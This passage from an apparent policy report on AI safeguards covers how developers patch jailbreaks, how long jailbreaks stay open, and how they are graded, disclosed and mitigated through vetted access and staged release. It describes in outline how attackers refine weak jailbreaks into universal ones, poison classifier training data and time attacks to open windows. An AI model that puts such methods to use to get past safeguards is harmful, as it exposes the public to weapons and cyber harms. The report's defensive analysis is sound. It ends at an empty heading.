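Retraining the classifier takes longer but targets the new jailbreak more precisely. The developer starts with a few examples of the attack, has a language model write many similar ones, and trains the classifier on these together with harmless requests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could produce a new classifier this way in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours. Deploying it sometimes took days. Overall, Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days.

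Developers can also change the rules a classifier learns from. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a design in which a language model generates the training examples, guided by a written list of permitted and forbidden content. If attackers exploit a subject the list doesn't cover, the developer can add that subject, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

Some jailbreaks require a change to the model or a new defence. Anthropic allowed weeks to months for attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness. A changed model also needs broader testing than a changed classifier, because additional training can affect behaviour unrelated to the jailbreak. The daily fixes in the example safety case cover the model as well as its classifiers, which looks optimistic compared with Anthropic's estimates. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason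 to grade a jailbreak as more severe.

These estimates from 2025 describe what the company could often do. The rapid-response section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report again lists what the timing depends on but gives no number of days.

### Evidence that retraining works

Anthropic's method builds on an experiment by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024). In *Rapid Response*, they proposed that developers stop seeking a perfect defence and learn to block whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. They tested this with six known attack strategies on GPT-4o and two small models with downloadable weights, each behind a classifier that screened incoming requests. In the main test, the defenders saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers compared five ways of using them.

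Retraining the classifier worked best, reducing the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240 and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Filters that searched for telltale text patterns also did well against the original kinds of attack, but lost much more of their effect against altered ones. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations.

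The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before retraining. That result may be too favourable, because Peng and colleagues took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection. They also assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which leaves out the problem of detection. They wrote the altered attacks in advance, so nobody studied the repaired system to find a way round it.

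Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from human red-teamers, sorted by date. After training on imitations of the earlier half, its classifier let through 0.53% of the later half, down from 11%. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, a persistent attacker would need about 190 attempts on average instead of 9, giving the developer many more chances to notice and ban the account. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, so this test doesn't show how attackers would respond to the new one either.

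Other researchers have tried to automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that recognises unfamiliar types of request and learns from them. The classifier needed a median of two updates to block every attack of a new type, half as many as a standard classifier trained in the same way, and it stayed more accurate on familiar requests. Retraining also gives attackers a new target, because *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that they can corrupt the examples a classifier learns from.

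### Whether a fix leaves similar jailbreaks open

The UK AI Security Institute repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's safeguards. This supports a common criticism of rapid response, that fixing one attack method leaves similar ones working.

Anthropic accepts part of the criticism, noting that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code and be confident that the flaw is gone, but a classifier learns the boundary between safe and dangerous requests from examples, and new examples may move only part of that boundary. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and UK government testers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. An attacker might do the same with any part of a jailbreak that still works after the developer's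 fix.

Developers reply that their fixes generalise. Anthropic reports that training a classifier against one category of jailbreak can protect against categories it was not trained on, and it expects its safeguards to get stronger as the fixes accumulate. The results on altered attacks and on later red-team prompts support this. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also supports it, reporting that every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack that already had a defence.

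All of this evidence comes from attacks that nobody had adapted to the repaired system. It is good evidence that fixes stop copies and simple variants. Stopping these is valuable once a method is public, because most people who try it can't do much more than copy it. It is much weaker evidence that fixes stop skilled attackers who examine the new version, for whom the repeated breaks of GPT-5.6 are more relevant.

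Developers could help settle the question by publishing how long testers needed to find each successive jailbreak. If the time rose from 5 hours in the first round to 50 in the fifth, the fixes would clearly be making new jailbreaks harder to find. If it stayed at 5 hours, there would be no sign that jailbreaks were running out, and each fix would only force an expert to spend a few more hours finding another.

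The answer also affects how many breaks a year a developer should plan for. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, the four people who got through all eight questions took an estimated average of 50 hours each. At that rate, one person with their skills could produce 26 breaks in 1,300 hours, less than a year of full-time work.

### The one-month grace period

Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical developer one month to respond when its risk estimate rises towards the threshold. In that time, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the model. They chose the month arbitrarily and then used a simulation to check whether it was short enough.

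In the simulation, attackers begin their projects at random times and persist for periods drawn from the experts' estimates. At first, their chances of success grow at the rate for the guarded model. On a chosen date, somebody releases a universal jailbreak that defeats the safeguards completely. From then on, each attacker keeps their progress and continues at the faster rate for the unguarded model. The researchers ran the simulation many times and recorded how the annual rate of harm changed.

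With the example inputs, the rate rose after the jailbreak appeared, crossed the threshold three months later, and eventually levelled off. The delay occurs because these attackers' projects take months, so better access doesn't let them finish at once. Since the developer responds within one month, it can act before the risk becomes unacceptable.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- **A broken safeguard gives no protection.** This is cautious, because many jailbreaks make the model's answers somewhat worse.
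- **An attacker's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and on which assistant they can use.** This lets the simulation handle people who are halfway through a project when the jailbreak appears.
- **The jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start.** This is optimistic, because a widely shared jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise not have tried.

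The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the promised one month begins only when the developer notices the rising risk. The developer therefore has two months to notice. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before the developer notices, a developer that takes the full month to respond will finish too late. For this reason, the AI Security Institute stresses that the developer needs a continuous signal of risk after release, for example from ongoing tests or a bounty.

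A developer should promise a response time that starts when it sees risk increasing towards the threshold. Clymer and colleagues use this starting point in one place, but in another they count from when the developer finds risk above the threshold. Under that later starting point, a developer could spend a month above its own limit without breaking its promise.

The simulation also leaves the jailbreak open indefinitely, so it doesn't show how quickly risk falls after a fix. Attackers keep the progress they made during the month, and some will succeed later because of it. A developer that adopts this method should add the fix to the simulation and check that risk stays below the threshold afterwards. Clymer and colleagues also recommend rehearsing the response before release.

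Anthropic made a comparable commitment in 2025. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument for the safeguards, the officer in charge of its scaling policy would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. That deadline is for reassessing the whole argument, so it is little guide to how quickly any single jailbreak would stop working.

### Calculating the deadline

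The simulation tests how long one jailbreak can stay open. A developer that expects many jailbreaks a year also needs to limit the total time they stay open, and it can calculate that limit from its risk estimates. The figures below are invented ones that the uplift model produced in the worked example.

Suppose that extra harm runs at 200 units a year while the safeguards hold and at 550 while a universal jailbreak is open, and that the threshold is 300. If *f* is the fraction of the year during which a jailbreak is open, extra harm for the year is:

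200 × (1 − *f*) + 550 × *f* = 200 + 350*f*

This reaches 300 when *f* is 100/350, or about 0.286. The safeguards may therefore be broken for about 104 days a year in total. Dividing the 104 days by the expected number of breaks gives the longest average exposure window:

| Universal jailbreaks per year | Longest average exposure window |
|---|---|
| 12 | 8.7 days |
| 26 | 4 days |
| 52 | 2 days |
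| 104 | 1 day |

At 26 breaks a year, a developer that takes 1 to 10 days to adjust a classifier would meet the four-day limit only with its faster fixes. The four days also include detection, so if the developer typically learns of a jailbreak three days after attackers start using it, it has one day left to reproduce the jailbreak and deploy a fix. A publicly promised response time that counts from the first report should therefore be shorter than the exposure window in the calculation.

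In 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. That is 37 to 73 days a year, or 235 to 270 units of extra harm in this example. But the forecast covers only publicly known jailbreaks. Anthropic also said it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down as similar to an open jailbreak, though worse. By that standard, the total for the contractors' conversations that ran without biological classifiers for eleven months would have been far above 104 days.

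The deadline depends heavily on how well the safeguards work when nobody has broken them. If extra harm were 250 units rather than 200 while the safeguards held, they could be broken for only 61 days a year, or 2.3 days per break at 26 breaks. At 290 units, the limit would be 14 days a year, or about 13 hours per break. A developer whose safeguards barely meet the threshold therefore has almost no time to repair them. The 200-unit figure should cover only periods without an open universal jailbreak. If the red team's results include jailbreaks that the developer found and fixed, the calculation counts some of the harm twice.

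A developer could promise a usual deadline for each fix and a limit on the total number of days jailbreaks stay open in a year. If the limit were 104 days and the developer closed 25 jailbreaks in two days each, a 26th could take 54 days without exceeding it. One difficult case then wouldn't make the claim about risk false, but a series of slow fixes would.

The calculation leaves out jailbreaks that nobody reports. Suppose the developer fixes all 26 reported jailbreaks in two days each, using 52 days of its 104-day limit. If two unreported jailbreaks each stayed open for a month, with no overlap between any of these periods, the total would exceed the limit, but the developer would have recorded only 52 days. The developer should reserve part of the limit for jailbreaks it doesn't know about, even though it can only guess how large that part should be.

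The calculation also treats each day separately, although attackers keep what they learned. At 26 breaks a year, someone working for six months would encounter about 13. If that person could save everything they needed from a single session, closing each jailbreak within four days would not stop them. If every attacker could do this, the extra harm would be 550 units. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might make a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, but thinks that people with months to spend are far more likely to benefit from ongoing advice. A developer could test this by giving participants in an uplift trial four days of unrestricted access and measuring how much of the benefit remains after access ends.

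### Slow harms and fast harms

A response time measured in days is most useful against projects that take months, such as a novice's attempt to build a biological weapon. OpenAI expects a novice to need repeated troubleshooting, and is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one safeguard. If the developer closes a jailbreak on the fourth day of a six-month project, the attacker loses the assistant they were relying on, probably with most of their problems still unsolved.

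Cyberattacks can also require many exchanges with the model, but an AI agent can complete hundreds of steps in an afternoon. In one of OpenAI's exploit-writing tests of GPT-5.6, the models worked under limits of two and six hours. GPT-6 Astra spent less than 12 hours on its exploit for a hardened system. An attacker who needed 12 hours per attack could complete eight in a row during a four-day exposure window. Even at Anthropic's fastest reported speed, creating and evaluating a new classifier takes one and a half to three hours, and that work can begin only after somebody notices the jailbreak.

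Attackers with fast methods can also choose when to attack. The 104-day calculation assumes that the ten attempts a year are spread evenly, so most happen while the safeguards are working. If an attack takes only a day, attackers can prepare their targets and wait for a jailbreak. If all ten did this, the added harm would be 550 units no matter how few days the safeguards were broken. Faster fixes would still help, because fewer attackers would hear about each jailbreak in time, but halving the exposure window would no longer halve the added harm.

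AI may be making fast attacks more common. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes attackers who use AI to work more quickly, against more targets and with fewer resources.

Biological harms don't always take longer to carry out than cyber harms. An intrusion into an industrial control system might take months of preparation, while a would-be poisoner might need only one answer. A developer should therefore estimate the shortest plausible time from the first useful answer to the harm for each kind of attack, and compare it with the whole exposure window, including the time needed for detection.

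A promise to fix jailbreaks within days shouldn't lower the risk estimate for attacks that finish sooner. Peng and colleagues warned in 2024 that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single malicious output can cause substantial harm. Against these faster attacks, the developer has to rely on making the jailbreak hard to find and on interrupting the attack in progress. A deadline for switching off the affected capability can still help, because staff can do that before they understand how the jailbreak works.

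## Monitoring, grading and reporting jailbreaks after release

Outsiders can check a developer's promise to fix jailbreaks within four days only if they can see when the four days began and ended. Developers have made other commitments about what they do after release, and some produce evidence that outsiders can use.

| Commitment | What an outsider can check | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
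| Continuous red teaming | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the effort and the results | Computing power and staff |
| Bug bounty | The rules and prizes, and the results if participants may publish them | Prizes, and time spent on worthless reports |
| Staffed reporting channel | Whether a report gets an answer, and how soon | Staff on duty day and night |
| Keeping traffic for review | The written policy, but not what reviewers find | Customers who can't accept it |
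| Account bans | How much misuse an account survives, if testers have permission to try | Honest customers banned by mistake |
| Notice to governments | Nothing, unless the government or the developer publishes it | Possible restrictions on the model |

Continuous red teaming is valuable, but outsiders can see almost none of it. OpenAI says it will run automated red teaming for as long as GPT-5.6 is in use. That could supply the continuous signal of risk that the UK AI Security Institute asks for, but customers would have no way of knowing if OpenAI stopped after two months. A developer could fix this by publishing each month how much computing power its red teaming used and how many new jailbreaks it found in the current version.

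Bug bounties get people outside the company to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) records a top prize of $25,000 the following year. Both programmes tested classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed, so the results are more useful for judging the next launch than the safeguards already in use. The prize also has to cover the cost of the search. If the search costs more than $14,000, as FAR.AI estimated for Fable 5, someone who wins $25,000 earns modest pay and everyone else loses money.

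A staffed reporting channel is the easiest commitment to test, since anyone can report a jailbreak and time the reply. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock.

Bans are harder to test. A red teamer could count how many forbidden requests they can send before the developer bans the account, but this breaks the developer's usage policy. Without written permission, the tester risks losing the account and perhaps being sued.

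### Keeping traffic for review

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, including those of business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company can't detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts unless it stores the data for a while. Staff can also search the stored traffic for earlier uses of a newly reported jailbreak and estimate when the exposure window opened.

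The search can cover only data that is still stored. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless it is investigating them or the law requires it to keep them. If attackers had used a jailbreak for ten weeks before anyone reported it, the developer might find evidence of only the last 30 days. An exposure window close to the retention limit should therefore be treated as a minimum. The limit matters less for a fast cyberattack than for a six-month weapons project, because reviewers could see only about a sixth of the project at any one time.

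Anthropic admitted that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers". According to InfoQ (2026), news emerged within a day of the launch that Microsoft had removed Fable 5 from the models its staff could use, because Microsoft's internal standard allowed no retention. Microsoft continued to offer the model to its customers.

Less than three months later, alongside Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a replacement for customers with strict privacy obligations, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It lets a customer store the traffic in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still examine a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, but send their warnings to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic reads the warnings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs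 stay in your cloud*. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

In November 2026, *Covered Models*, Anthropic's policy page for its most capable models, still sets a default retention period of 30 days. Eligible customers can temporarily choose to have nothing stored while they wait for the new system. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers by 23 November. In August, OpenAI announced its own system for monitoring without retaining customers' data, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

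This arrangement suits cases in which the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen password to plan attacks, the bank's security team has good reason to act on the warning. The arrangement suits jailbreaks less well, because the bank's staff may stop the thief without recognising that they have seen a new way past the classifiers. Anthropic's announcement also mentions no duty to report such discoveries, so Anthropic could remain unaware of a jailbreak that still works on other customers' accounts.

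The added risk may be small, because the eligible customers are mostly large firms with their own controls, and the live classifiers and account enforcement still cover all their traffic. But "we monitor usage for 30 days" no longer accurately describes the whole service. A safety case that relies on monitoring should state what share of traffic the developer can search after learning of a jailbreak, what share only the customer can search, and what share nobody keeps.

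### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic also promises to notify the government when it identifies "significant" jailbreaks, and to share the repaired safeguards so that officials can test them. It promises to do this quickly but doesn't say within how many hours, although some laws now set deadlines for serious incidents. Notifying the government can hurt the company. In June, the US government restricted Fable 5 after learning of a reported jailbreak. A company that judges whether a jailbreak is significant therefore has a motive to decide that it isn't, and until recently officials had no common measure for checking that decision.

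At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do as much | Expert-level results, or a large saving of experts' time |
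| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | One specific flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models turns the method into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the method? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

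Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak might produce work that impresses a professional hacker, but only for someone with years of experience prompting language models. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however public or easy it is. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the multiple were five, one CJS-4 would be as serious as 25 CJS-2s, so a developer shouldn't publish an average level.

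Graders may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak exposed a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This rule stops a company from using its discretion to lower the level of an embarrassing result. But it doesn't restrict the four axis scores, so a company could still get a lower level by scoring each axis slightly lower.

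Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the grade severe. The same finding today would be graded CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

That is sensible for an old flaw that defenders have had years to repair, but more troubling when the existing tools include other companies' AI models, as they do on this scale. Suppose a jailbreak of one model is graded CJS-3, and a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The jailbreak's capability gain falls to zero and so does its grade, although attackers are better off than before. Comparing a whole model with its rivals lets risk gradually rise in the same way. A published grade should therefore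 state the date and the tools the grader used for comparison.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws a different warning from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies relied largely on these scores to decide what to repair first, but the scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach. A jailbreak grade has a similar gap, because the same method does far more damage in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic considers active exploitation when deciding how urgently to respond, but exploitation isn't one of the four axes.

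### Two jailbreaks, graded

Someone might post a prompt on a public forum that anyone can paste in to get the model's help with intrusions, malware and exploits for many kinds of software, well enough to save experienced hackers weeks of work. This jailbreak would score high on capability gain because it helps experts, on breadth because it covers many tasks, on ease because it works first time, and on discoverability because it is public. It would be rated CJS-4, the level Anthropic gave a similar example, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

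On the same day, a million people on social media see a screenshot of the model explaining SQL injection, a common way of attacking the database behind a website, with an example that appears in beginners' tutorials. The capability gain is zero, so the level is CJS-0 regardless of how many people see it. The screenshot could still embarrass a developer that had made the mistake of promising its model would never discuss such attacks.

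Small changes to either case make grading harder. If a researcher had found the universal method after months of work and told only the developer, its discoverability score would be zero and its total lower. A leak would raise the total sharply, so somebody would have to grade the method again. If the screenshot showed an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of companies use, its breadth score would be zero because it concerns a single flaw, but the grader could raise the final level.

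The draft covers only cyberattacks. Grading a jailbreak that unlocks help with a biological weapon requires different comparisons, such as with what a novice could learn from textbooks, and different experts to make them.

### Who can report a jailbreak, and who can talk about it

A grade is useful only if the jailbreak reaches someone who will grade it fairly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that this often doesn't happen in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they know the process well and would benefit if it improved.

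Their simplest complaint is that many companies give people nowhere to report a jailbreak. They say Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

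The problem extends beyond the largest developers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI, and the companies that had disclosure policies often excluded jailbreaks from them.

Companies that have a channel for reporting jailbreaks often require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks that unlock help with biological and chemical weapons, but participants have to apply, be accepted and sign. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model is vulnerable to the same method. Someone who refuses to sign can stay silent or publish,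 but publishing a working method before it is fixed helps attackers.

They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, usually by criteria they don't publish. Developers like to announce that testers found no universal jailbreak, which gives them a reason not to accept that a reported jailbreak is universal. Gleave says that companies dispute the severity of findings even from FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and that they set the timetable for fixes alone. Fear of lawsuits may make this worse, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

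Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Jailbreaks that reveal a fundamental weakness do take that kind of effort, but many others need only a retrained classifier, and a slow repair is a reason to hear about the problem sooner. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback form, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method behind it, and they got no acknowledgement.

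Anthropic has gone furthest towards meeting the criticism, though only for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, share it with other developers, and publish it after settling the timing with the company. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, though it has warned that researchers without a well-paid, legitimate way to report jailbreaks might sell them to criminals.

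Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber than about biology because the US government pressured it over cyber. A better reason for some of the difference is also that a fix can leave similar jailbreaks working, so a detailed account of a patched biological jailbreak may help someone find the next one. That justifies keeping the prompts and the model's answers secret for a long time, but not hiding that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose nearly the same division. They would let agreements restrict disclosure of full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay, and to inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

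They propose an independent clearing house for the longer term. It would take reports all year, grade them by one standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at once. Developers would have a limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish, and would jointly fund the rewards. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done much of this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers don't have to respond to the reports.

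A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which spies and criminals would want to steal. It would also show each report to more people before anyone had fixed the problem, and a developer with a weak model might get a warning it couldn't act on in time. These risks seem manageable for most cyber jailbreaks. For biological ones, it might be better to send each developer only the material that works on its own model.

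### Figures a developer could publish

The tasks Barton-Cooper and Gleave list for the clearing house include publishing how often each model's safeguards fail, how badly they fail, and how long repairs take. A developer could publish the same figures now. Each figure can be manipulated, so it needs other information alongside it.

| Figure | How a developer could improve it without improving safety | What to publish with it |
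|---|---|---|
| Breaks by severity | Grade them low, merge several into one, or stop looking | Scores on each axis, counting rules and search effort |
| Median time to fix | Split easy cases into many, or start the clock late | Dates of first known use, report, confirmation and fix |
| Longest time to fix | Leave out jailbreaks that are still open | The age of every open jailbreak |
| Share found by outsiders | Make reporting difficult, or count contractors as staff | Reports received, accepted and rejected |

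The median fix time is particularly easy to improve. A developer that fixes three jailbreaks in 1, 10 and 30 days has a median of 10 days. If it records the quickest one as five separate variants, the median falls to 1 day, even though attackers have access for just as long.

Leaving out unfinished cases can hide even more. If a developer fixes 25 jailbreaks in two days each and one in 54 days, the median time is two days, the average is four and the longest is 54. But if the slow one is still open when the developer writes its annual report, and the report covers only completed fixes, all three figures are two days.

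When the clock starts matters just as much. Anthropic's promise to begin deploying protections against the most severe cyber jailbreaks takes effect only once it confirms their severity, so a slow confirmation wouldn't break the promise. A developer also has to define "fixed". A lenient definition would count a jailbreak as fixed if it used to work every time and now works one time in ten, but an attacker who can retry would need only ten attempts on average.

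The share of jailbreaks found by outsiders has no obvious target, because a high share may mean that the developer's own team is weak or that its reporting channel works well, while a low share may mean that the team is excellent or that outsiders have no way to report anything. Anthropic wants its internal red team to outperform all its bounty participants combined, and the share would fairly test that goal as long as outsiders had an open reporting channel and a reason to use it.

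A developer can estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered from the overlap between those its staff find and those outsiders find, if the two groups search the same version separately. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose the staff find 20 jailbreaks and the outsiders find 15, with 5 on both lists. The outsiders found a quarter of the staff's jailbreaks, so their 15 are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be about 60. The two groups found 30 different jailbreaks between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

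The true number is probably higher than the estimate, because both groups tend to find the easy jailbreaks and miss the same difficult ones. The estimate would still help the developer decide how much to allow for jailbreaks that nobody reports. A bounty on classifiers that aren't yet in use is a good time to do the count, because the developer can leave every jailbreak open until both groups have finished.

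## Options when patching cannot keep risk below the threshold

When attacks finish before the developer can deploy a fix, the developer has to limit what the model does or who can use it. The options below are ordered from mildest to most severe.

| Option | What the developer can promise | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Sending sensitive requests to a weaker model | A flagged request gets only the weaker model's help | The stronger model answers a flagged request |
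| Reserving capabilities for vetted users | Nobody outside the approved group can use them | An unapproved person uses them |
| Staged release | Access widens only on stated dates or conditions | The developer widens it without meeting them |
| Withdrawing access | The model goes offline within a stated time of a named event | It still answers after the deadline |
| Not releasing | No outsider can use the model | Someone steals or leaks it |

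### Sending sensitive requests to a weaker model

At Fable 5's launch, when a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. OpenAI instead lets users retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a less capable model.

This makes the classifier's mistakes less harmful to users. When it flags a programmer's harmless request, the programmer gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal, so the developer can set a wider safety margin. That margin still seriously inconveniences some users. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who had paid for the new model mostly got answers from the old one.

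Routing risky requests to a weaker model does not stop a jailbreak that the classifier misses, because the stronger model then answers as usual. The weaker model may also be dangerous on its own. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker's instructions were often vague, and the models filled in the technical steps. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. A developer that sends risky requests to an older model should therefore publish a risk estimate for that model too.

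### Reserving capabilities for vetted users

Uren concludes from the same case that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate security work without knowing the user's intent. Vetting users gives a rough indication of their intent.

OpenAI began this kind of vetting with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and now offers two tiers of access under the name Daybreak, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. The public version of Sol completed 1.5%, and Sol through Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests because the model's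 training still led it to refuse. But a Blue user who got past that training with a jailbreak would face no cyber classifier.

OpenAI has since widened the programme. In November it announced a successor model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, for Daybreak members, and approved partners can build Daybreak models into their own security products, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

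Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, under the name Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and in June it invited about 150 more. On 6 October it announced that Glasswing members would move to the highest of three tiers in a broader scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes the current model, Mythos 5.2, in every tier:

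- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply with a photo ID and a paid plan, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised break-in tests and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

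A safety case that still describes Mythos-class models as restricted to a few dozen partners would therefore be out of date.

Imperfect vetting can keep risk below a threshold. The ten attackers in the worked example add a total of 550 units of harm when they have unrestricted help. If the public model gave them no help, vetting that kept out a typical five of the ten would cut the total to 275, under the limit of 300.

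The condition about the public model is the hard one to meet. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a good enough jailbreak of Fable would give an attacker much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Training a separate model offers more protection, since no jailbreak of the public Sol can extract skills that only GPT-5.6-Cyber learned. But Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard-length version of one of OpenAI's exploit-writing tests, which suggests that the public model already has much of the dangerous ability. A developer that says it has reserved a capability should specify whether the public model lacks it or has it behind safeguards.

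Vetted access can also fail through a dishonest employee, a stolen password or a customer who resells access. OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts in September. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. Neither measure stops an approved user who decides to commit a crime, so the developer still needs to monitor these accounts.

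Legitimate users face paperwork and delays. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications in two weeks but says reviews are taking longer because of high demand. A small testing firm without a recognised credential has to show a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, regardless of their skill.

### Staged release

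Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public less than three months after limiting access to a handful of organisations (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In April, the company had planned to try its new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk. That order is sensible because the developer can learn from a break on the weaker model with less risk of harm.

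Releasing a model in stages also gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same tools. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Attackers can exploit a flaw until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the fix, so a promise of 90 days' early access would be easy to check but might achieve little. The AI developer could instead promise to delay wider release until fixes were available for a stated share of the serious flaws.

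A first stage with few incidents is poor evidence that the safeguards will hold in the next one. Two hundred organisations scanning their own code have little reason to try to break the safeguards, and their version of the model may have fewer of them. Large numbers of hostile users will first attack the full system when it is released to the public.

Everyone outside the first group has to wait, including small companies whose software may be just as exposed. The large technology firms and banks in the group also get a better model before their competitors do.

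### Withdrawing access

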